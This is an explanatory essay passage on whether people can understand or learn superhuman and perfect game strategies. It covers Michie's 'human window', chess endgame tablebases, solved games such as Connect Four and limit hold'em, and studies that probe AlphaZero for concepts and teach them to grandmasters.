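Chunks may not explain all of chess skill. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe experiments in which players had to move quickly or count backwards while thinking. This hurt experts' play more than novices', though it should have had little effect on experts if they relied only on recognising patterns. Other studies found no difference between experts and novices in how they search. One proposed compromise is that novices become experts by searching better, and experts become grandmasters by recognising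 patterns better.

### The human window

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, asked which strategies a person could carry out, given the memory and calculation each requires. At one extreme, a person would look up every answer in a table, which takes a huge memory and almost no calculation. At the other, they would work everything out from the basic rules, which takes little memory and a huge amount of calculation. People can use only the strategies between these extremes, a range Michie called the human window.

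Multiplying two three-digit numbers shows how a method can keep both memory and calculation manageable. A person could memorise all 810,000 products, or add the first number to itself hundreds of times. The school method takes a table of 100 products, nine small multiplications and some addition. Perfect chess has two known forms, a search program and a complete table, but people can follow neither because the program needs too much calculation and the table too much memory. For people to play perfect chess, somebody would have to find a method that, like the school method, keeps both within human limits.

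Michie thought it was dangerous for machines to work in ways people could not follow when people were responsible for the results. In 1983 he and Danny Kopec wrote a report for the European Community about the mismatch between machine representations and human concepts in systems that people had to supervise. In 1988 he proposed a test for programs that learn, which he called the ultra-strong criterion. A program passes if it can teach people what it has learned well enough that they outperform people who studied the same data by themselves.

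Stephen Muggleton, Ute Schmid and colleagues met this criterion in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018). Their program learned logical rules from examples. Each rule defined a relation similar to "grandparent" or "ancestor". Participants couldn't work out an unfamiliar relation from the examples alone, but could apply the program's rule correctly after reading it. People can therefore easily use some ideas that they would struggle to find themselves.

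Lun Ai, Muggleton and colleagues then asked when such a rule does harm, in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2021). They turned the human window into two conditions:

- The rule must be simple enough to learn. The longer its definition, the more possible rules a learner has to tell apart, and there is a limit to how many a person can manage.
- Using the rule must take less mental effort than solving the problem without it.

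The researchers predicted that breaking the first condition would make people worse at the task, and that breaking the second would leave them no better off. Participants learned noughts and crosses disguised as a game about islands, so that they couldn't use tricks they already knew. Some studied only examples of good and bad moves, while others also read rules that a program had learned. The rule for forcing a win in two moves met both conditions, and people who read it did better than those who studied only examples. The rule for a win in three moves was too complicated to meet the first condition, and people who read it did worse than those who studied only examples.

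Surprisingly, a correct rule could do harm, perhaps because people tried to follow it when they only half understood it and their own methods would have served them better. The results come from noughts and crosses, which has only nine squares, so they don't show where people's limit is for anything larger. But if three moves of that game can be too much for people, an adviser can't assume that a true and complete explanation will help.

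### Machines run out of computation too

Griffiths's argument depends on a machine having enough computing power for its problem, and no machine has enough for large problems. If the post office were 60 streets away, there would be 3⁶⁰ routes, or about 4 × 10²⁸, and even a planner with a million times as much computing power would need some way to avoid checking them all. If it knew a good stopping place every six streets, it would have to check only 7,290. *Less is More* (Cohen, Hinaut and colleagues, 2025) makes a case similar to Griffiths's about brains and describes modern AI as facing virtually no restrictions on time, data or computing power. That may be true for answering an email, but not for finding a drug among all possible molecules.

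Griffiths partly accepts this. He expects a space probe with little power and a slow connection to Earth to think somewhat like a person, because it would share all three limits.

Simon gave a more general reason to expect complex things to be built from parts in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 pieces each. Tempus adds one piece at a time, and if he is interrupted, the unfinished watch falls apart. Hora builds stable units of ten pieces, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so an interruption undoes only the unit he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is 1 per cent for every piece added, Hora completes about nine in ten units at the first attempt, while Tempus completes about one watch in 23,000 attempts. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long to make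 a watch, but an exact calculation gives about 2,000.

He argued that evolution and human problem-solving both resemble Hora's method, so the complex things in the world tend to be nearly decomposable. The pieces inside each part of such a system affect one another strongly, while the parts affect one another only weakly. You can therefore study a part by itself over a short time, and over a longer time you need to know only the overall effect of the other parts.

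The watchmakers would gain little from making units if interruptions were rare. With one interruption in every million pieces, Tempus would finish 999 watches out of 1,000 at the first attempt. Units help more when the task is large relative to the maker's reliability, just as subgoals help more when the problem is large relative to the planner's computing power. It takes experiments to find out whether trained and evolved networks divide into parts in practice.

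Even if machines need to divide their plans into parts, people may not be able to understand those parts. A person can perhaps compare the 27 routes between stops three streets apart. A computer can compare the 3.5 billion routes between stops 20 streets apart, so it doesn't need to stop more often. Its plan would have parts, but each would be far too large for a person to check. A machine can also save computation without subgoals, as the Go programs do when they estimate who is winning.

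Simon noticed a problem with his own evidence. He wrote that if important systems exist that don't divide into parts, people may largely fail to observe or understand them. The systems we know well could be nearly decomposable because those are the ones we can study.

### What notation and teaching can change

Mathematicians work with five-dimensional spaces every day, although Halford concluded from his experiments that we would not be able to understand a five-dimensional world. They can't picture such a space, but they don't need to relate all five dimensions in one step. To find the distance between two points, for example, they add five squared differences instead of three and take the square root.

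A statistician can handle a five-way interaction in the same way. It has 32 bars, and a simple rule gives half a plus sign and half a minus sign. Adding them up with those signs gives one number for the size of the interaction. The limit of four therefore applies to what people can relate at once, but on paper they can relate things one after another.

But the method gives the statistician a number, and they may not understand how the five variables work together. *Planning Following Stroke* illustrates this drawback with speed, which relates distance to time. A driver who reads speed from a dial can treat it as a single item, which leaves more room in working memory. While they think of it that way, they lose access to the relation between distance and time, so they can't work out from the dial alone how their speed would change if the same trip took longer.

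A chunk therefore works well when its details don't matter to the rest of the problem, which is also what makes a system nearly decomposable. The driver can ignore the engine because the car reacts mainly to a few overall quantities such as speed. If 30 switches interacted so that each of their roughly one billion combinations had an unrelated effect, any chunk would hide something important. New concepts can help people find parts they hadn't noticed, but only in a system that has such parts.

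When people learn a strategy in parts, the order of teaching matters. In *Explanatory Machine Learning for Sequential Human Teaching* (2023), Ai and colleagues taught people to merge two sorted lists and to sort a list from scratch. Starting with the simpler task helped, and some participants rediscovered the strategy of splitting a list, sorting the pieces and merging them. The teaching took minutes, whereas Simon and Chase guessed that a chess master has spent between 10,000 and 50,000 hours looking at positions.

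### Whether people can understand anything explicable

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can understand any explanation. Part of his argument comes from the theory of computation, in which any universal computer can do whatever another one can, given enough time and memory. He holds that brains are universal in this sense, so a more intelligent being could think faster and remember more but could not have a kind of thought that we can't. People can also use machines to add memory and speed. He also argues that claiming part of the world is beyond explanation is no better than claiming that magic exists.

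Carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. With enough paper and patience, you could do all of a chess program's arithmetic by hand and arrive at its move, but you might still not know why the move was good. Deutsch would agree that following instructions isn't enough, because for him understanding means having a good explanation. His claim therefore applies only where a good explanation exists, so a brute fact of the kind Gwern described would not count against it.

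The phrase "given enough time" is a bigger problem. In a lifetime of a million hours, someone who checked one step a second without sleeping could check at most 3.6 billion steps, and written-out strategies can easily be longer. At this speed, checking the written-out win would take nine months for the ten-move game and nearly 700 years for a fourteen-move game. A thousand people could check the longer win in about eight months, but each would see only a thousandth of the argument and have to trust the others for the rest.

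Deutsch can answer that people would look for a shorter explanation, and they have often found one, as with Nim. But one may not exist, since in any fixed system of axioms for arithmetic, some short theorems have only enormous proofs. Even a short explanation may depend on concepts that take ten years to learn. Deutsch may be right about what humanity could eventually understand, but a person who has to approve or reject a strategy by Friday can use only concepts they know or can learn by then.

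## What completely solved games and puzzles show

Computers have completely solved a few small games, as well as chess endgames with few pieces. Anyone can look up the best move in these, so nobody has to extrapolate from strong play to perfect play, as p.b. did from AlphaZero. Players have been trying to learn from these solutions since the 1970s, and how much they learn varies a lot by game.

### Working backwards from checkmate

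In *How God plays chess*, Friedel (2018) recounts how the computer scientist Ken Thompson explained tablebases to him. Thompson's example was king and queen against king and rook, which has about 1.9 million positions. The program first marks with a 0 every position in which Black is in checkmate. It then marks with a 1 every position from which White can reach a 0 in one move. Next it looks for positions where it is Black's turn and every legal move leads to a marked position. Black can't escape mate in these, so the program marks them with a 2. It keeps stepping back half a move at a time until it finds nothing more to mark.

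A mainframe took half a day to calculate the number of half-moves to a win for more than 1.7 million positions in this chess endgame. The longest win took 61 half-moves, so White never needs more than 31 moves to finish a won position. The tables for larger endgames depend on those for smaller ones, because every capture leads to a table with one piece fewer.

| Pieces, including kings | Positions | Longest win, in moves to mate |
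| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 368,079 | 28 |
| 4 | 125 million | 43 |
| 5 | 26 billion | 127 |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 262 |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 549 |

According to Lichess's *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, the most compact seven-piece chess endgame tables took five months to compute and were finished in 2018. They fill 18.4 terabytes, or about a third of a bit per position. The positions must therefore contain a lot of regularity, though much of it is probably as obvious as "an extra queen wins".

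Chess has about 38 quadrillion positions with eight pieces. Full eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon", but Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial table of 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes), released in 2025. It covers positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file, so neither can promote unless one side makes a capture. These make up 1.3 per cent of eight-piece positions but about half of those that arise in real games.

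### What "best" means in a table

People in the forum dispute cited the 262-move win, in which a rook and knight beat two knights. Lewis Stiller found the position in 1991. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through the moves and thought a grandmaster would understand them no better than someone who had learned chess the day before.

This is the hardest case among 3.8 trillion, though, and most wins are much shorter. The counts in *Chess endgame news* (Haworth, 2019) imply that in the endgame of king and pawn against king, White can safely promote the pawn within five moves in 83 per cent of the won positions where White is to move, and only three positions need 19 moves.

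The moves also look strange partly because most tables rank winning moves by speed. Some count the moves to checkmate, while others count the moves to "conversion", which means checkmate, a winning capture or a winning promotion. In one simple position, White's queen can take a rook and give mate on the third move, or ignore the rook and give mate on the second. Nearly everybody would take the rook, but a table that counts to mate ranks that move below the faster mate. Marc Bourzutschky, who built the partial eight-piece table, prefers to count to conversion. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* gives as a reason that players usually look for a clear win and don't worry about the exact path to mate.

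Thompson told Friedel that in drawn positions, where all drawing moves count as equal, his program would sometimes give up its queen for the rook. The move looks absurd, and no deep idea is hidden behind it.

The move a table ranks first may be impossible to explain, even when a slower winning move has a good explanation. The table also shows which other moves win, but people have had to work out for themselves which of those moves form a plan that a person could remember.

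### Playing against the queen-and-rook table

In the late 1970s Thompson's table defended the rook's side against Walter Browne, a grandmaster and United States champion. Friedel says that Browne started from one of the two positions that need the full 31 moves. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so Browne had 19 moves to spare, but he still failed to win. In *Browne v Belle*, the Chess.com member DavidMMIX notes that Browne conceded the draw after 45 moves. Browne won a second game, which DavidMMIX dates to 1978. Its last 16 moves repeat one device, zugzwang, in which the defender would be safe if they could pass, but every legal move worsens their position.

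Friedel later got Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov to try the same endgame in a press room. They failed too, and laughed in amazement at the defence. Peter Leko, a 14-year-old staying at Friedel's house, also lost his first attempt. But he lay awake working on it and announced at breakfast that he had found the method. He then beat the computer with what Friedel calls flawless play.

Friedel's story is an anecdote, and "flawless" presumably means that Leko never made a move that gave up the win, which is easier than always choosing the fastest win. Still, two world champions' failure in a hurried session was little evidence of whether a method existed. Browne and Leko each found one that worked, without needing to know the table's 1.7 million numbers.

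### Roycroft and the two bishops

John Roycroft, who edited a magazine about chess endgames, made a much longer attempt. He had already shown that a person could master one of these endgames. When Danny Kopec and Tim Niblett tested him on rook against knight, he played the won positions without error. For the next study he picked two bishops against a knight, which he expected to be too complex for an unaided specialist to master thoroughly.

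Chess players had believed since 1851 that the knight's side could usually draw by setting up a fortress, a defensive formation published by Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz. In 1983 Thompson's table showed that the bishops win from almost every position, although winning the knight can take 66 moves. In October 1984 Roycroft agreed to study the endgame without the table, except for 12 lines of play already taken from it, but with any other aid. One test measured how well he could play after this study, and a second measured how well he could play once he had unlimited access to the table. For any position, the table gave all the best moves and the number of moves left, but no reasons.

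Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, report that Roycroft could not master the whole endgame but achieved at least partial mastery. His own description of a longest win shows where he got stuck. He divided it into five phases:

1. White frees a trapped king or bishop, which may take a dozen moves.
2. White drives Black out of the centre, and Black sets up the fortress. This takes about 14 moves.
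3. White manoeuvres for about 8 moves to reach one of only four known positions that force the black king out of the fortress for good.
4. For more than 20 moves, Black seems to be constantly on the verge of escaping. Roycroft found nothing about this phase in any textbook and described its "excruciating slowness and mystery".
5. White wins the knight in the last 12 moves or so.

Four of these phases have a purpose that a club player could understand. The exception is the fourth phase, which makes up nearly a third of the win and has been described only by how it feels. So this strategy can be partly broken down into stages that people understand, and Roycroft identified some of them after experts had believed for 130 years that the win didn't exist.

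### Three readings of a 71-move win

Michie and Jean Hayes-Michie then studied queen against two bishops, which they considered even harder to understand. They sent one 71-move win to 13 masters and endgame analysts and asked them to describe its main features or phases. Only three replied, and they asked to remain anonymous.

The three experts interpreted the win differently. The first saw recurring features, such as the queen suddenly moving far away to control important squares, but no special phases. The second divided the win at moves 5, 24 and 60. The third divided it at moves 10 and 43, and compared the queen to a sheepdog driving the black pieces into a pen while the white king looks on like the shepherd. If the win had obvious phases, we would expect at least two experts to divide it at the same point.

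In his reply, the second analyst recognised all the short manoeuvres he picked out, such as pins, forks and zugzwangs, but he couldn't find any pattern in their order. He suspected that "quite possibly there is no such organized pattern", and wondered whether the phases people invent when they translate such play into human terms exist at all. He also thought that the best players can hardly foresee a tenth of the distance. On his account, a person can follow almost any short stretch of the win without knowing how to produce the whole.

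Three replies about one line of play are weak evidence, and he said that more examples would have helped. He also doubted that the missing pattern matters much to players. They only need an organised way to win, even if it isn't the shortest, and teachers can devise patterns for them, "real or imaginary".

Michie hoped that machines would eventually find the missing concepts and teach them to people. One of his group's programs, CIGOL, could invent a concept from examples. In a demonstration, a user entered two illegal positions in which the kings stood diagonally next to each other. CIGOL first proposed a rule that was too broad, which the user rejected. It then proposed a new relation that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6, and prompted the user to name it. The user typed "adjacent", a concept that every beginner already has. Michie and Hayes-Michie concluded that they had made accessible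 problems that were previously too complex to program. Their chess results did not come close to the 71-move win.

### Nunn's books and the smallest pawn endgame

The grandmaster and mathematician John Nunn, one of the 13 people on the mailing list, did more than anyone else to turn the tables into advice. In three books published between 1992 and 1995, he worked through more than twenty of Thompson's endgames. Haworth credits the books with correcting older theory, identifying new patterns and making theories simple enough to use at the board. He also quotes the end of the last book, where Nunn was confident that endgames would continue to be explained "in more human friendly terms".

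It is unclear how fully simple rules can capture even king and pawn against king, the simplest chess endgame with a pawn. Players learn it through a few ideas. The best known is the opposition, in which the kings face each other with one square between them and whoever has to move must give way. In more than three quarters of the positions that White wins with Black to move, White only has to run the pawn up the board. But a player of master strength missed a win in one study, and programmers who tried to write a complete set of rules kept finding exceptions, however many rules they added.

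A person doesn't need the complete set of rules, because they can calculate. Haworth points out that a player who can win every position up to a certain depth can win deeper ones by searching a few moves ahead for a position they know. Three or four ideas and a little calculation may therefore replace hundreds of rules. This supports Nunn in endgames where a known position is only a few moves away. Calculation helps much less in Roycroft's fourth phase, where the nearest known position may be 20 moves away.

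The tables also contain some beauty. A chess study is a composed position with a surprising and usually unique solution, and Elkies (2001) argues that Thompson's tables have made a particularly significant contribution to the art. In a study by Harold van der Heijden from that year, White draws by moving the king to one square when the square next to it looks just as good. The reason is a zugzwang three moves later, which anyone can see once somebody points it out. This is the kind of play p.b. had in mind. But composers search through enormous numbers of positions to find the few like this, so their studies show that elegant perfect play exists but not how common it is. Tables have also spoiled some studies. Erik Pogosyants composed one that ends with White castling to give checkmate, and a table later showed that White can also win by pushing a pawn.

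### The Rubik's cube

A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements. In 2010 Tomas Rokicki and three colleagues announced a proof that 20 moves are always enough to solve it, where any turn of one face counts as a move. Some arrangements need all 20.

You can show on paper that some arrangements of a Rubik's Cube need at least 17 moves to solve. There are 18 possible first moves, since each of the six faces can turn in three ways, and 15 useful choices for each later move, because turning the same face twice in a row is a waste. Sequences of up to 16 moves can therefore reach at most about 8.5 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, which is less than a fifth of the total. Nobody has a similarly short argument that 20 moves are always enough. Proving that took about 35 years of computer time, spread over many machines at Google.

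Rokicki and his colleagues never made a lookup table of the shortest solutions to the Rubik's Cube, although Griffiths wrote that the solutions sit in one. At one byte per arrangement, such a table would fill 43 million terabytes. Rokicki's team split the arrangements into 2.2 billion sets of 19.5 billion each, then used symmetry and overlaps to cut the number of sets they had to process to about 56 million. They searched each set only until every arrangement had a solution of 20 moves or fewer, whether or not it was the shortest. To find the shortest solution for a particular cube, a program has to search for it, using much smaller tables.

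Griffiths chose the cube as an example of planning without subgoals, but the proof used one. Its sets come from a method by Herbert Kociemba, one of the four researchers. The method first brings the cube to a state that can be solved with any turns of the top and bottom but only half turns of the other four faces. The shortest solutions may not reach this state until the cube is solved, but the researchers couldn't have covered 4.3 × 10¹⁹ cases without some such division.

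People who solve the cube for speed typically use 50 to 60 moves, although most arrangements have a solution of 17 or 18. Their solutions are longer because their methods build the cube in stages, so that they have to watch only a few pieces at a time. In contests for the fewest moves, where contestants get an hour and a sheet of paper, the best solvers average in the low twenties. Many of them now use Kociemba's subgoal, called domino reduction, which made a computer's search manageable and also helps people get within a few moves of the shortest solution.

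### Connect Four

In Connect Four, two players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to get four in a line wins. James Allen and Victor Allis independently solved the game in October 1988, showing that the first player can force a win by starting in the middle column.

Allis's program relied on nine strategic rules, each proven to work. Under one of them, claimeven, the second player always plays in the column the opponent has just used. Because each column has six squares, this gives the second player every square in rows two, four and six. The first player then can't complete a vertical line, because the discs in each column alternate, or a diagonal line, because any four squares on a diagonal include two in even rows. The first player can still complete horizontal lines in the odd rows, but the other rules can stop many of those.

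The program looked for a combination of rules that blocked every line the opponent might still complete, with no two rules needing the same square for different purposes. If it found one, that proved the opponent couldn't win. It searched through possible moves only when the rules weren't enough. To play perfectly as the first player in real time, it also used a stored list of about half a million positions.

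A person can learn why whole families of positions are safe, but Allis's complete winning strategy for Connect Four is still far too large for anyone to memorise. It is much smaller than a table of all 4.5 trillion positions, which fills 89.6 gigabytes in a version that Markus Böck computed in 2025. That comparison slightly overstates how compact the strategy is, because Allis's list omits positions that a perfect first player would never reach. A programmer who publishes as 2swap has recently taken this approach further. In that solution, the first player follows a compact map of the opening to a diagram, which then gives the reply to every later move without any search.

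Connect Four probably allows this because discs never move. Once a player is guaranteed a certain square, that guarantee lasts for the rest of the game, and the player can think about one region without worrying about the others. In a chess endgame without pawns, a queen can cross the board in one move, so few guarantees of that kind last.

### Limit hold'em

The solution of heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, is at the other extreme. Michael Bowling and three colleagues at the University of Alberta announced it in 2015. Their program played against itself and, for every decision, kept a running total of how much better each alternative would have done. It then chose the alternatives with higher totals more often. After two months on thousands of processor cores, it reached a strategy that falls short of perfect play by less than a thousandth of the larger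 compulsory bet per hand. That margin is so small that somebody who played against the strategy for 12 hours a day for 70 years couldn't be confident of having found an edge.

Even after compression, the computation needed more than ten terabytes. The program that generated the strategy is short, so the strategy again has a short description but no short explanation. Players have learned a few things from it. For example, the first player to act before the shared cards appear should almost always raise or fold rather than just call, which settled an old argument. But such lessons are a tiny fraction of the strategy, and the simplified rules that people can use at the table lose money against an opponent who knows how to respond.

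Part of the difficulty is that the right action with one hand depends on what the player does with all the others. A bluff works only because the player often makes the same bet with a strong hand. A player who bluffs more with one weak hand must bluff less with another, or the opponent can profit by calling more often. Looking at one hand alone therefore can't fully explain why a player should bluff with it 30 per cent of the time rather than 40.

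### Search, insight and patterns nobody has found

Manheim objected to the endgame example because exhaustive search isn't intelligence. That is a fair description of how Thompson's program works, but if a position has only one winning move, even a player with perfect insight has to choose the same move as the table. Such a player would therefore have to make the 20 moves that baffled Roycroft.

The objection is stronger when the tables are used to predict how clever but limited players will behave. These players have no reason to want the fastest win. Like Browne and Leko, they will prefer a win they can find reliably, which may well be one they can explain. Modern chess programs, which combine search with learned judgement, improve very little when given access to endgame tables. Judgement and a limited search can therefore replace nearly all of the tables' stored detail in practice, although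 the judgement may be no easier to understand than the tables.

Nobody can build such tables for medicine or politics, or even for the whole of chess. Thompson told Friedel that just storing the solution to chess would require dismantling a planetary system. Even among the small games where we can inspect perfect strategies, they vary so much, from tidy rules in Connect Four to careful balancing in poker, that they give little basis for predicting perfect strategies elsewhere.

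When nobody has found a pattern, it is also hard to tell whether one exists, because few people have looked. The suspicion that queen against two bishops has no organised pattern comes from one of three analysts, who had studied a single win. Experts were wrong for 130 years about whether two bishops beat a knight, and the queen-against-rook method that eluded two world champions took a teenager one night. But Roycroft had a perfect source of answers and strong reasons to persist, and he still couldn't explain the middle of the win. His failure makes a short explanation in the ordinary vocabulary of chess less likely, but it is much weaker evidence against an explanation that uses concepts nobody has invented yet.

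A more informative test would fix the vocabulary and the number of rules in advance, then measure how often the best rules of that size preserve a win. If doubling the number of rules barely helped, that would be evidence against a short explanation in that vocabulary. Scoring the rules on whether they win, not how quickly, would also remove the strangeness that arises only because the table selects the fastest wins.

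## What people have learned from superhuman game players

The best guides to the whole of chess or Go are programs that beat every human player but still make mistakes. p.b. expected that as these programs improved, their play would become more beautiful and they would stop making the ugly moves that King described.

### Deep Blue and AlphaZero

Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, attribute Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov largely to hardware that could calculate 200 million moves a second. But in the second game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue slowly built up an advantage and then left Kasparov no chance to counterattack. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, Kasparov and other grandmasters were astonished by how sophisticated and creative this was. Kasparov accused IBM of cheating and stood by the accusation for nearly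 20 years.

AlphaZero's play has won more affection than Deep Blue's. Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, called AlphaZero his hero in 2019 and said it had made him a very different player in style. But the comparison is a poor test of p.b.'s claim, because the two programs differ in method as well as strength. Deep Blue relied on chess knowledge that experts had programmed into it, whereas AlphaZero learned from its own games. The public also saw few of AlphaZero's games at first, ten in December 2017 and another 200 a year later. If somebody picked the most interesting ones, that selection would make AlphaZero's play look more beautiful than it usually is.

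Some of AlphaZero's moves are plainly not beautiful. In one drawn queen endgame, it pushed a pawn that forced the draw at once. A grandmaster who studied the position called this the worst of the drawing moves in practice, since Black could have played on without risk and hoped for a mistake. AlphaZero had learned by playing an opponent as strong as itself and was never rewarded for making the game difficult for its opponent, so, like the endgame tables, it had no basis for choosing one drawing move over another.

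### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

For this question, whether people can follow a program's play matters more than whether they admire it. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for familiar chess ideas inside the program.

AlphaZero's neural network turns a position into a long list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, each of which produces a new list. To find out whether a layer holds information about an idea, such as how freely the pieces can move, the researchers fitted a probe. A probe multiplies each number z in the layer by a weight w and adds up the results:

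probe = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

where b is a constant. They chose the weights using up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested the probe on 30,000 others. If a probe works better on the trained network than on the raw board or an untrained network, training has made that information easier to extract.

Many human ideas turned up this way, although AlphaZero was trained without any human games. Most became much easier to detect after about 32,000 of the million training steps. The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position using only how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens one side had. The best-fitting weights settled close to the piece values in beginners' books, so King's point about piece values holds even for a program that was not given them.

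This is good evidence that some human concepts reflect the game itself and not just the limits of human minds. Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, scores threats with a formula that people wrote. AlphaZero's internal numbers matched this formula more and more closely early in training, but less closely as it became stronger. Strong players may stop using the human idea of a threat, or AlphaZero may have found a better version of it, one that a human expert would also prefer to Stockfish's formula.

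McGrath and colleagues also used a program to find recurring patterns in the network without human labels, and most of those in the later layers remain unexplained. A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the information the probe detects. For example, probes could detect a measure of imbalance between the two sides' pieces in the early layers, but that measure had almost no effect on AlphaZero's evaluations.

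Kramnik compared versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. The version from step 32,000 won all 100 games against the version from step 16,000, which he explained by saying that it valued the pieces more accurately. The version from step 64,000 won 79 games against the one from step 32,000 and lost only one. He thought the main difference was that it evaluated king safety better. A club player could follow both explanations, but they cover only the first few per cent of training, so they don't show whether the later improvements can be explained as briefly.

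AlphaZero's training didn't always lead to the same strategy. In the Ruy Lopez, a popular chess opening, Black has two main replies that many experts consider equally good. Researchers trained AlphaZero four times. In two of the runs, the network gave one reply a probability of about 90 per cent, and in the other two it gave the other reply nearly as high a probability. A particular AlphaZero's preference might therefore come from the random start of its training rather than from any advantage in chess.

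### Finding concepts that people might not have

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't know, and to teach them to grandmasters. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge and represented it as a vector, a list of weights for the numbers in one of the network's layers.

AlphaZero chooses its moves by combining the network with a search through possible continuations. In each position, the researchers compared the line of play that the search preferred with a clearly worse one. They assumed that some idea lay behind the preference, so they looked for a vector v that satisfied

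v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t. Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's numbers after t moves of the better and worse lines, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, which were 2, 5 and 1 in the better line and 2, 3 and 4 in the worse one. The weights 0, 1 and 0 would give scores of 5 and 3, so they would pass.

From the vectors that passed, the program chose the one whose weights had the smallest sum, ignoring minus signs. This tends to set most weights to zero, which keeps the concept concise. The condition as printed would also allow a vector of all zeros, so the program presumably required some minimum gap between the scores. To get difficult positions, the researchers took 3,974 from AlphaZero's own games, using ones where the finished program and a slightly weaker version chose different moves.

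Researchers checked the method on chess themes that people already teach, such as the use of open files. Adding a theme's vector to the network's internal numbers could help AlphaZero solve more puzzles on that theme, which suggests that the vectors capture something the program uses.

The researchers next tested whether each concept could be taught. For each one, they collected prototypes, which are positions where the concept's vector favoured AlphaZero's preferred line at every step. They chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on the best move in fewer than 20 per cent of these positions. They trained the student on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. Students learned much more from a concept's prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

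This step eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. The researchers attribute the loss to the rule for choosing a student, so some of the eliminated concepts may have been teachable but had no suitable student.

The last filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network, and extracted basic patterns from each group. They tried to rebuild each concept's vector from a limited number of these patterns. A concept passed if AlphaZero's patterns always gave a smaller error than the same number of human patterns. Of the remaining concepts, 27.1 per cent failed. Out of 1,000 candidates, only 17 or 18 would survive both filters.

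The filter measures novelty by comparing what happens in games, so an idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to play could count as novel.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The participants were Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Dommaraju Gukesh, who later became world champion. Each studied three or four concepts at home, with four puzzles per concept in each phase:

1. They spent two hours choosing moves in the first set of puzzles and writing down their thoughts.
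2. They spent an hour looking at the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines.
3. They spent two hours on new puzzles drawn from the same concepts.

Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or described the concepts in words. These are their anonymous scores:

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
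| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the players improved from 25 per cent to 46 per cent. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the later journal version, gives the last score as 7 of 15, or 47 per cent. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total, but this seems to count the first set twice, because those puzzles appeared again in the second phase.

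Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, any set of whole-number changes that fits these figures has a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would probably still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

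The published account mentions no control group, such as grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines in between. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may just have primed the players to look for strange moves, though they think top players are less susceptible to this because they already search for non-obvious ideas. They had a good control for the student networks, because they trained some of them on random AlphaZero positions. Teaching some of the grandmasters from random positions would have shown whether they learned the particular concepts or only a general habit of looking for strange moves.

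An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, but AlphaZero isn't perfect. In one drawn position where several other moves were just as good, the grandmaster suggested two of them. Players also got no credit if they found the right move but gave incorrect reasons, or if they mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but finally chose another. The second case happened often in the last phase.

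The study also doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's ideas people could learn, because it tested only those that another network had already learned from examples. The search method favoured simple ideas, since it could find only one at a time and only those that a weighted sum with few weights could capture.

### Understanding a move without naming the concept

One puzzle fits p.b.'s prediction very well. The grandmaster developed White's bishop directly to the square e3. AlphaZero first puts it on g5, where Black can chase it away by moving a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king, though the detour looks like a waste of time. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn hadn't moved. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called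 the bishop move clever.

The move therefore has a short explanation in ordinary chess terms. It is harder to say what this puzzle has in common with the others that illustrate the same concept. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses to serve long-term and preventive aims, often while improving the placement of one's pieces. That could describe much good chess, and they concede that the exact connection may not be obvious. Still, the grandmaster who trained on this concept solved none of four puzzles before training and two of four afterward.

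If that improvement was real, the grandmaster had learned a new chunk that nobody could put into words. Such a chunk would be enough to improve someone's play but, like an experienced physicist's intuition, it would give a judge no argument to check.

The researchers tried to describe the new concepts by their connections to known ones. They drew a link whenever one concept's presence in a position helped to predict another's. The network had 791 concepts and 29 per cent of all possible links, so each concept helped to predict about 228 others on average. This gives only a little support to Putera's picture of an overwhelming web, because concepts can occur in the same positions without being hard to understand separately, and the test for a link would produce some links by chance.

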